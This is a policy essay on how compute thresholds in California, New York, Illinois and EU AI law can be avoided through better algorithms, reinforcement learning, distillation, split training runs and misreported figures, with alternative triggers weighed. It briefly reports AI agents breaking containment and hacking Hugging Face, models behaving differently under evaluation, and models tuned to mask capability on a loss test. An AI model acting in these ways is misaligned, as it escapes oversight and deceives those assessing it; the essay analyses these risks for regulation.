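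Outsiders can only guess which models exceed 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models do, and that Opus 5.5 probably does. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fall below the threshold, and that Opus 5.0 might too. Nesov earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the first Opus 4 models, so even a well-informed outsider may have put them on the wrong side of the threshold. Kaplan notes that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

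### Frontier developers with models that are not frontier models

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trained model A with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025. In 2026, it trains model B from scratch with 8 × 10^25 operations, and B outperforms A on every test.

The company is still a frontier developer because it trained A. The status does not expire, so the company keeps it even if it stops selling A. Its revenue makes it a large frontier developer, which must publish a risk framework.

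But B is not a frontier model, and SB 53 ties most of the practical duties to frontier models.

| Duty | Model A, 2 × 10^26 | Model B, 8 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| California: transparency report at deployment | Yes | No |
| California: critical safety incident reports | Yes | No |
| California: coverage by the published risk framework | Yes | Only if the company chooses |
| California: summaries of assessed risks from internal use | Yes | No |
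| EU: notification as a systemic-risk model | Yes | Yes |

The result is the same in New York and Illinois. A newcomer that trains only model B has even fewer duties, because it has never become a frontier developer. In Illinois, the first company will at least have a yearly auditor from 2028, who could ask how it calculated B's compute, while the newcomer will have no auditor.

California's attorney general would struggle to argue that the law covers B anyway. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, so only the legislature can now bring B within the law. The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations instead.

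Not every incident involving a model above 10^26 is reportable. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state took the position that SB 53's reporting threshold was not met when OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face.

The EU threshold for notification is ten times lower, so B exceeds it eightfold. Kaplan's statement therefore does not imply that any Claude model falls below the EU threshold. A model would have to use less than a tenth of the compute he mentions, and he did not say whether any did.

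### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, for example through a sparser architecture, cleaner data or a better way of adjusting the weights. Kaplan considers it the main source of recent gains in model capabilities. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that it accounts for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress.

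Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls as follows:

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in December 2025 will take 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. It will drop below the EU threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months.

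The older estimate of a doubling every nine months equals a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, the compute needed for the same capability would take 30 months to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The EU's lower threshold therefore gives regulators between one and three extra years, depending on which estimate is right.

These rates are hard to estimate because they depend on which models researchers compare. Progress looks very rapid when researchers compare efficient models with an earlier one that reached the frontier through a huge amount of compute and mediocre algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. The gain at 10^26 operations may therefore differ from the gain researchers measure at 10^22.

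Efficiency may also be improving faster. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But more compute or better data could also lower the loss, so this doesn't directly measure efficiency.

Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and that one round of improvements since then has cut the operations needed for the same ability by a factor of about three. A new model of that ability would then take about 10^26 operations, the threshold a model must exceed to be covered in California. A further small improvement would put the model comfortably below the threshold.

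Finding these methods also takes compute, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a developer that runs thousands of experiments to reduce the compute needed for its final training run does not have to count the failed ones, even in the EU. Its overall compute use can therefore grow while its models' official totals fall.

### Reinforcement learning

Moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning does not lower a developer's total, but an operation of reinforcement learning can add far more ability than another operation of pre-training.

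Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which received additional training in reasoning and writes out longer reasoning before it answers. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. These are estimates, since OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

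DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better-documented case. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute. If a developer added a fifth to the compute of a base model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, it would have a very different model, but the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 operations, still below the state threshold.

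More recent figures support the same conclusion. Kaplan compared several models on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 despite having almost the same pre-training loss, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses but scored 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The comparison is imperfect because the test settings varied, and the scores don't show how much compute the reinforcement learning used.

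The timing of progress in the industry is weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. But OpenAI did not release the first version of o1 until that September, so reinforcement learning can hardly explain the start of the acceleration.

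Developers may eventually exhaust this advantage. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. A developer that uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training doubles the amount counted toward the threshold, and the gains that require the least compute will probably come first.

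### Compute used to answer

A model can also perform better by using more compute on each answer. It can write a long chain of reasoning before answering, or write many attempts and select the best. A company can also run hundreds of copies that divide a task between them. None of the compute thresholds counts this compute when customers use the finished model, because training is over.

Researchers have tried to estimate how much training compute this can replace:

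- Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained many systems to play the board game Hex. Ten times more training compute replaced about 15 times more search during play.
- Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, surveyed several techniques and found that a developer could typically save a factor of about ten in training by using ten to a hundred times more compute per answer.
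- Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally...*, gave a small language model extra compute to solve mathematics problems. It could outperform a model 14 times larger, but only on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, more pre-training worked better.

By the second estimate, a model trained with 10^25 operations could match one trained with 10^26 if it used a hundred times as much computation per answer. Suppose the smaller model has 100 billion parameters and normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer, which takes 2 × 10^14 operations. Matching the larger model would take 2 × 10^16 operations per answer, so the developer would use up the 9 × 10^25 operations saved in training after about 4.5 billion answers. A chatbot with 100 million questions a day would reach that total in 45 days, so its developer would do better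 to train the larger model. A company with a few thousand specialised customers might never reach it.

That is little comfort for public safety, since someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few very expensive answers.

All three estimates predate the current models, which developers train to reason at length. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the models of 2026. The older estimates also apply best where a computer can easily check an answer, as in mathematics and programming, because generating many attempts helps only if something can identify the good ones. A legislature would therefore not find a reliable rate for converting answering compute into training compute.

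Tools have a similar effect. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) found that most of the techniques it studied, which included tools and prompting, were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the benchmarks they improved. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes the underlying model a much better programmer by connecting it to external tools, without raising the compute count.

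### The worry that thresholds will cover too many models

A year and a half ago, many researchers worried about the opposite problem. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast a median of 165 models above 10^25 operations (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% range 45 to 148) by the end of 2028.

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projection ranged from about 10 in a conservative scenario to 80 in an aggressive one. Epoch AI assumed that the compute of the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. It counted each new training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 counted as one model. A law that treats every post-trained version as a separate model would cover more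 models.

Kaplan's statement suggests these forecasts are somewhat high for the 10^26 threshold. If one of the leading companies releases most of its models below 10^26, the number of models above the threshold grows more slowly than the number of frontier releases. The forecasts also rely on outsiders' compute estimates. If Kaplan is right that estimates for Claude were too high, and estimates for other companies' models were too, some of the models in the data were never above the threshold.

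Even so, the error may mostly be in the timing. If every estimate were three times too high and the 4.6-fold growth trend continued, the number of models would reach each forecast level about nine months late. Kumar and Manning's forecast date is still two years away, and Nesov expects Anthropic's next large model to use around 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Their forecast for 10^25 is less affected, since a model can be far below the US threshold and still above the EU's.

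Nobody can check the forecasts against an official count, because the US states' transparency reports need not include compute and the EU notifications are confidential. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had to rely on outside analysts, who estimated that a few models were above 10^26 operations as of October 2025.

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November 2026 that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden small developers. The article puts leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. That may be true of the largest models, but a threshold of 10^26 would exempt most of Anthropic's 2026 releases along with the small developers.

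A legislature would have to lower the threshold about sixfold a year to keep covering a fixed level of dangerous capability, but raise it about 4.6-fold a year to keep covering only the few largest models. A fixed threshold achieves neither goal, so legislators have to decide whether to regulate dangerous models or leading ones.

### Why a low count does not reveal its cause

Suppose the AI Office asks about a model that performs like a frontier model from two years earlier, which was trained with 10^26 operations. The provider reports training its model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half of the EU threshold.

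The office would expect about 1.6 × 10^25 with a gain of 2.5 times a year, and 2.8 × 10^24 with a gain of six times a year. The reported figure lies between the two, so it is believable. But the provider might also have used 1.5 × 10^25 and either left out its synthetic data or falsified its logs, and the model's test scores would be the same in each case.

Erben and colleagues' proposal to compare declared compute with test scores therefore becomes less useful as algorithms improve. The gap between the two expectations grows by a factor of about 2.4 every year, and any false figure within that range looks like ordinary progress. A company with unusually good researchers could also declare a true figure outside the range and be wrongly suspected.

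The office could ask the provider to demonstrate its efficiency by training small models with the old and new methods. If Davidson is right about scale, an honest provider might fail this test because its methods show their full benefit only in a large run. Logs from the actual run and records of where the training data came from would be better evidence. Providers keep these details from competitors, but an honest provider has a strong reason to show them to a regulator in confidence.

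A model's compute count can also be low because of both efficiency and distillation. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may owe some of its ability to distillation from a Mythos model. If so, its count would be low partly because Anthropic used compute on the Mythos model. That would not be gaming either, but a regulator would need to know about the Mythos model to understand the low count.

### Whether compute still works as a first filter

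In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that compute thresholds, as governments have designed them, are short-sighted and likely to fail. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. She points to small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms the older Falcon 180B.

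That comparison exaggerates the difference in compute, because Llama trained on far more text. By the formula 6 · P · D, Llama used about 7 × 10^23 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon used 3.8 × 10^24 to train on 3.5 trillion. Llama therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, despite having 22 times fewer parameters. A fivefold reduction can still take a model from well above a threshold to well below it.

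Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but defend it as an initial filter because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. They argue that further scrutiny, such as testing, of models above the threshold should then determine what their developers have to do. Epoch AI takes a similar view because it expects new capabilities to keep appearing first in the models trained with the most compute.

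The two positions are closer than they sound, and their disagreement depends largely on what happens to a model that the filter misses. A harmless model above the threshold means some extra work for its developer and the regulator, whereas a dangerous model below it may get no scrutiny. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore suits the EU, where the Commission can still designate a model that the filter misses, but it is much less convincing for California, which has no similar way to designate one.

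Hooker recommends thresholds that move with the field, combined with other indicators of risk. Kumar and Manning tested one moving threshold, which covers models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But if the largest run used 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^26, and the efficient Claude models would be further below the threshold than they are today.

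## Drafting definitions that are harder to game

Legislators can close many gaps by counting compute more carefully, but no counting rule will cover a capable model that needed little compute. Some critics would therefore drop the compute threshold. Others would keep it and add a second test, a rule against avoidance, or a duty to report compute item by item.

### The case against compute thresholds

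In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the American policy writer Dean Ball accepts that a threshold was a reasonable way to get a few large companies to talk to the Biden administration, but doubts that it can support anything lasting. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year, including startups. If legislators raise the threshold to exempt them, it misses efficient small models. Ball points out that 18 months after GPT-4's launch, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

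He also expects developers to train single models across several data centres. If cloud companies had to identify customers above a compute threshold, a customer could then avoid being identified by renting less than that amount from each company. Splitting the training this way would not avoid the duties in the EU and the US states, where a model's operations count wherever the chips are, but it would make the total harder to check.

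Ball developed the argument with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They accept that laws often rely on proxies, but consider training compute a poor one now that models gain so much from reinforcement learning and from thinking longer. They also think training compute will become harder to define. They ask whether running a model counts as training if it keeps learning from its users after release, and whether the law should cover a successor trained below the threshold using an architecture that a covered model invented.

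Each question has several defensible answers, so two states using the same wording could reach different conclusions about the same model. Developers would have a reason to pick the answers that keep them under the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training practices. This would be expensive for both sides, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the gain in safety would not match the cost.

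The drafting problem looks more manageable than they suggest. Eleven days after their paper appeared, the European Commission published rules on synthetic data and failed experiments, two of their examples. Their objection about coverage is harder to answer, and Anthropic's 2026 models are evidence for it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that scaling up pre-training helped regulators, who could track purchases of chips and energy and roughly predict what a training run would produce. Regulators lose some of both advantages when progress comes from other sources.

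Defenders of thresholds reply that the law needs some way to exempt small developers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. Anyone who wants to remove them therefore has to propose another exemption.

### Duties that attach to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly. The rules could apply to companies whose yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, exceeds a set amount.

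A legal trigger based on the company rather than the model closes most of these loopholes. A covered company gains nothing by splitting a training run, distilling a model or leaving out synthetic data, because its duties do not depend on any one model's total training compute. The state laws adopt this approach only in part. Their $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model, and most of the duties still apply to frontier models.

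The revenue test also misses well-funded laboratories that sell little. A spending threshold of $500 million a year would cover a laboratory that spends $1.2 billion on chips and researchers but earns $20 million.

That limit would still miss a laboratory with a smaller budget. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so a laboratory could pay for two such runs a year and stay well below $500 million. A limit of $100 million would cover anyone who buys 10^26 operations in a year at those prices. It would also cover a retailer with a large team working on product recommendations, unless the law counted only spending on general-purpose models, which legislators would still have to define.

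Companies could game a spending test in several ways:

- **Timing:** a laboratory that spends $900 million between October and March could report $450 million in each calendar year. Counting any period of 12 months would prevent this.
- **Accounting:** a company that buys chips for $1 billion and writes them off over five years records $200 million a year, while one that rents the same chips records the full rent. Legislators could count chip-hours instead of expenses.
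- **Ownership:** an investor could fund six laboratories that spend $90 million each. A rule that adds affiliates together usually depends on control, so minority stakes might escape it. New York's wording on groups "acting in concert" would help if the laboratories share a plan.

A covered company also has to know which models to report on. If the law doesn't specify them, the company could describe its best-known product in detail and omit a stronger internal model. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for some requirements on individual models. A legislature could require covered companies to list every general-purpose model above a low threshold, such as 10^24 operations, and to give full information about the most capable ones, released or not. A company would then gain very little by lowering a model's operation count by a few per cent.

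The main drawback of this approach is that it exempts small companies with dangerous models. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that costs $140 million today will cost about $4 million in two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mostly concerned with new kinds of risk, which they expect to appear first at the largest developers. A company trigger suits that concern, but it would not help much against a small company whose model can assist with biological weapons.

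### A threshold that follows the largest run

Kumar and Manning's moving threshold, a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, would keep the number of covered models steady. Applying it requires knowing how large that run was, so a regulator would have to collect compute figures and publish at least the highest one.

A developer with several models could gain by overstating its largest run. Suppose that run used 2 × 10^27 operations, which puts the threshold at 2 × 10^26. With a 30% margin of error, like the one the European Commission allows, the developer could report 2.6 × 10^27. The threshold would rise to 2.6 × 10^26, and the developer's second model, at 2.5 × 10^26, would no longer be covered. The regulator could avoid this by using the lower end of the margin.

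A very large training run also exempts rivals' models even when no one is trying to game the threshold. If one company trains a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold rises to 10^27, and any models below that level are no longer covered, although they are as capable as before. A legislature could cap the threshold, but it would then again have a fixed number to update.

### Cost triggers

The effect of a cost trigger depends heavily on whether the law joins it to the compute threshold with "and" or "or". SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At the prices above, the cost condition makes no difference, because a run that large costs $140 million. If prices halved, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and that would become the effective threshold. Ball notes this effect, which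 spares smaller companies as compute gets cheaper. Joining the conditions with "and" also gives developers a second way to stay outside the law.

If a definition covers models that meet either a compute threshold or a cost threshold, the cost threshold can capture compute that a developer cannot count, such as the compute used to generate answers it buys from a competitor's model. Casper and colleagues recommended a separate threshold for development cost for this reason.

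The obvious way to game a cost trigger is to understate the price of compute. A company that owns its chips might value them at $1 an hour instead of the market's $2, so that a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations costs $84 million instead of $168 million. SB 1047 prevented this by requiring companies to use average market prices for cloud computing. But a cost calculated that way is the compute count multiplied by a price, so any error in the count also makes the cost wrong. A cost trigger adds more to a compute trigger if it also includes purchased data, payments for other companies' models and salaries, which all leave invoices or payroll records.

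### Capability tests

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado urges Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a definition based directly on the capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address, and update it regularly. A capability test would cover efficient, distilled, merged and modified models alike, because it doesn't depend on how a developer achieved those capabilities.

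However, the test can only be run once a model exists, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Researchers also disagree about which properties matter. A reporting duty is partly meant to gather evidence on that question, so a law that waits for agreement would start too late.

Developers could also lower a model's score by choosing how it is tested. Suppose the law covers models that score at least 145 on some index, and a model scores 149 when it reasons at length but 143 when it answers quickly. The developer would prefer to submit the lower score. The law should require developers to submit the model's highest score across all the settings they sell or use internally, tested with the tools it has in each setting.

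Some errors would not be the developer's fault, because a model that behaves differently under test may appear weaker than it is. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. An independent tester with permission to fine-tune the model can partly correct for this, but such access is expensive and developers guard it closely.

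A compute threshold for early notice and a capability test at the end of training would complement each other. The EU has a partial version of this system, but the European Commission decides when to examine a model below the threshold.

### Designation by the European Commission

When the European Commission considers designating a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic-risk model, it must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act:

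- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or estimates of training cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
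- the number of registered end users

The Act sets no weights or minimum scores, so a small distilled model could qualify mainly because of its test results, and a cheap model could qualify mainly because many European companies depend on it.

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can ask the provider for information and, if that is not enough, evaluate the model itself. A provider can request a reassessment from six months after the decision, but must give new, detailed and objective reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

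A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations has to show that the model is weak, whereas the Commission has to show that a model below that threshold is strong before designating it. The provider's duties then begin only with the Commission's decision, so staying just under the threshold gains the provider time. That may be enough if it replaces its models every six months. A provider could also keep its user numbers down by selling through a reseller whose customers never register with the provider, although the Commission could still rely on the other criteria.

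No designation of a model below the threshold has become public. The Commission may not have needed one so far, since the EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. But the power to designate may deter gaming even when the Commission does not use it. A lawyer cannot promise a company at 9.9 × 10^24 operations that it will have no duties in the EU, whereas a lawyer in California can say so with some confidence at 9.9 × 10^25.

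### Pre-training loss as a trigger

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring progress by pre-training loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that developers agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He meant the limits to restrain development, but a legislature could also use pre-training loss for reporting, by requiring developers to declare any model whose loss falls below a fixed value.

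The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of how badly a model predicts each token of a test text:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The typical probability (the geometric mean) is 41% at a loss of 0.90 and 50% at 0.70. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale.

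Unlike a compute threshold, a loss trigger still requires developers to declare a model if better algorithms let them reach the same loss with a third of the compute. It also removes the need to decide whether compute used for synthetic data or failed experiments counts.

A trigger based on loss would miss most of what reinforcement learning adds. It would miss the gains from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, for example, because the two models had similar losses. Loss can even rank models in the wrong order. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 had a loss of about 0.90 and scored 149. A trigger at 0.88 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed o3, the stronger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that OpenAI's chart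 shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure this gap. Among open reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as at the open-model frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models. If it does, a fixed loss trigger would also go out of date.

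Companies' figures are not comparable either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note that OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase, which outsiders do not have. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one model splits a text into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, so its total loss is 900. A second model that predicts the whole text equally well but splits it into 1,300 tokens has an average loss of 0.69. A developer that wanted to avoid a declaration could switch to fewer, longer tokens to raise its average loss. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would prevent this, and a third party could supply a common test text.

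Other tricks are harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A subtler version would be enough to escape a legal trigger. If a model with a loss of 0.69 learns to give one test token in every thousand a probability of one in a billion, its loss rises to about 0.71, and a short round of later training might reverse the change. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data and try to bring out hidden abilities by further training. They admit that some cases would be unclear, such as a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at once.

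Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data but rejected loss alone as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) lists his three objections: loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, developers can worsen the figure with almost no downside, and a limit on pre-training would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. The third objection matters less for a reporting duty, since few companies would redesign their training to avoid reporting. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

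Faisal also reports Kaplan's view that a model's loss indicates its minimum capability but not its maximum. A legislature could therefore require developers to declare any model that exceeds a compute threshold or has a low enough loss. A high loss would not exempt a model that exceeds the compute threshold.

### A rule against deliberate splitting

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer with $27,000 might try to avoid the report by making three deposits of $9,000. If the bank knows that the deposits come from the same person on the same business day, it must add them together, whatever the customer's reasons. Section 5324 of Title 31 of the United States Code also makes it an offence to split transactions in order to evade the report, even over several days and at several banks, and even if the money was obtained legally.

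In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the customer knew splitting the money was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. Prosecutors now have to show that the customer knew about the reporting duty and split the money to avoid it.

An AI developer's lawyers will know about the compute threshold, so proving purpose would be harder than proving knowledge. Few people have an innocent reason for making three deposits of $9,000, but developers continue training old checkpoints, generate synthetic data and distil models for ordinary commercial reasons. A company can nearly always say that it wanted to save money. If prosecutors had to prove that avoidance was the only purpose, they would rarely win.

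Tax law offers a more practical standard. The EU's 2016 directive against tax avoidance lets authorities ignore an artificial arrangement if a tax advantage was "one of the main purposes". A similar clause for AI could cover a model if the computing operations used to develop it exceeded the threshold when the regulator added up everything split between stages, models or companies, and if staying below the threshold was one of the developer's main purposes. The first condition protects a developer that found a better algorithm or stopped a run early, because it really did use less compute.

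Suppose a company plans a single training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations in March. In April its lawyers circulate a note about the threshold, and in May it moves a quarter of the work to a subsidiary, which costs more and has no technical benefit. The extra cost is better evidence of avoidance than the note, since a careful company would ask its lawyers about the threshold anyway. Companies would soon learn to keep such plans out of their emails, so the clause would catch clumsy avoidance more often than skilful avoidance.

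The banking rule also shows the risks of such a clause. Federal agents seized money from small businesses that had split deposits of lawful income, until Congress restricted such seizures by the tax service in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. For training runs, requiring a late declaration and a fine would be more proportionate than creating a criminal offence. A legislature should also adopt the simple adding rule first, because it needs no proof of motive.

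Researchers call the equivalent practice in AI "compute structuring". Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe three forms:

- **Sequential workloads:** the developer trains in stages, each below the reporting threshold, and passes the weights from one cloud account or provider to the next.
- **Disaggregated workloads:** several accounts train copies of the model at the same time and periodically exchange updates.
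- **Masking:** the developer makes training look like something else, such as a weather simulation.

The researchers propose detection rather than a legal test of intent. Cloud companies would verify their customers, classify each large job from data such as chip use and network traffic, and report the largest jobs to a central body that could link them. The researchers aim to slow evasion, since they do not expect to make it impossible. They assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, and would count the scheme as a success if evading detection made training take three years or more, because the model would by then be out of date.

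Splitting a run into stages is the easiest method, since the training hardly changes. Training at several sites is harder. The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite used models of up to about a billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Their proposal would help a regulator find hidden operations, but not decide whether known operations belong to the same model. It also depends on cloud records, so it would be less useful against a company that owns its data centres.

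### Itemised compute reports

Regulators could settle many counting disputes if developers reported each type of compute separately instead of as a single total. The table shows a fictional model trained partly on text generated by another company's free, open model. Figures are in units of 10^25 operations.

| Item | Operations | Narrow reading of US state laws | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
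|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, updating weights | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, writing attempts | 1.6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Running the teacher, unpublished text | 1.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training a reward model | 0.2 | No | No | Yes |
| Discarded branches | 1.4 | No | No | Yes |
| Recomputation | 2.3 | No | No | Yes |
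| **Total** | **14.4** | **7.8** | **10.5** | **14.4** |

The same model is below 10^26 operations by the first count and above it by the other two. If its developer reports only 7.8 × 10^25, nobody can tell what it left out. Casper and colleagues object to the Frontier Model Forum's exclusions of discarded branches and recomputation because developers could use them to hide a large part of their work. An itemised report lets a regulator exclude an item and still see how large it is. The rule could apply from a tenth of the threshold, so that a developer would have to report even if its own total stayed below the full threshold.

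Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more ambitious way to check a slowdown in AI development. Each company would log all its workloads in GPU-hours, with details such as the type of work, user, chip, model and data, and publish totals by category. A regulator could convert GPU-hours into operations if it also knew how fast the chips ran.

The main way to game such a log is to mislabel entries, for example by recording a training job as customer service. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak against a company determined to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to expose a large hidden run, but not to settle whether a model reported at 9.5 × 10^25 had crossed a 10^26 threshold, since adding 6% gives 1.007 × 10^26.

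Anthropic already publishes a snapshot of how it divides its compute between activities, so at least one large developer can produce such figures. Competitors can learn less from company-wide totals than from figures for each model, which a regulator would probably have to keep confidential.

### Who can change the definitions

Any of these definitions will need updating, and the power to do so differs widely:

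| Jurisdiction | Who can change the threshold | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | No change known |
| California | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York | The legislature | Removed the cost and distillation tests in March 2026 |
| Illinois | The legislature | None; the law takes effect in January 2027 |
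| South Korea | The government, by presidential decree | No change known since the Act took effect in January 2026 |

The Commission has the broadest power. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires it to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks or indicators when advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object. Maldonado's comparison, written after Illinois passed its law in July 2026, still gives the EU threshold as 10^25. The Commission can also revise its counting rules more quickly by issuing new guidelines, which need nobody's consent.

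A power to change the threshold quickly can disrupt developers, which plan large training runs months in advance. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^24 halfway through a run, a company could face duties it had no reason to expect. But if the new threshold applied only to runs started after a set date, companies would hurry to start runs before then, or claim that a new run continues an old one. Applying the change to every model released more than six months after the announcement would be harder to game, because a release date is easier to prove than the start of a run.

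In the United States, Congress could replace the state definitions. Maldonado reports that a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, uses the same definition as the states. If Congress wanted an agency to update the definition, the statute would have to grant that power explicitly. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and that under the major questions doctrine they expect clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political significance. An agency that stretched the word "frontier" to cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would probably lose in court.

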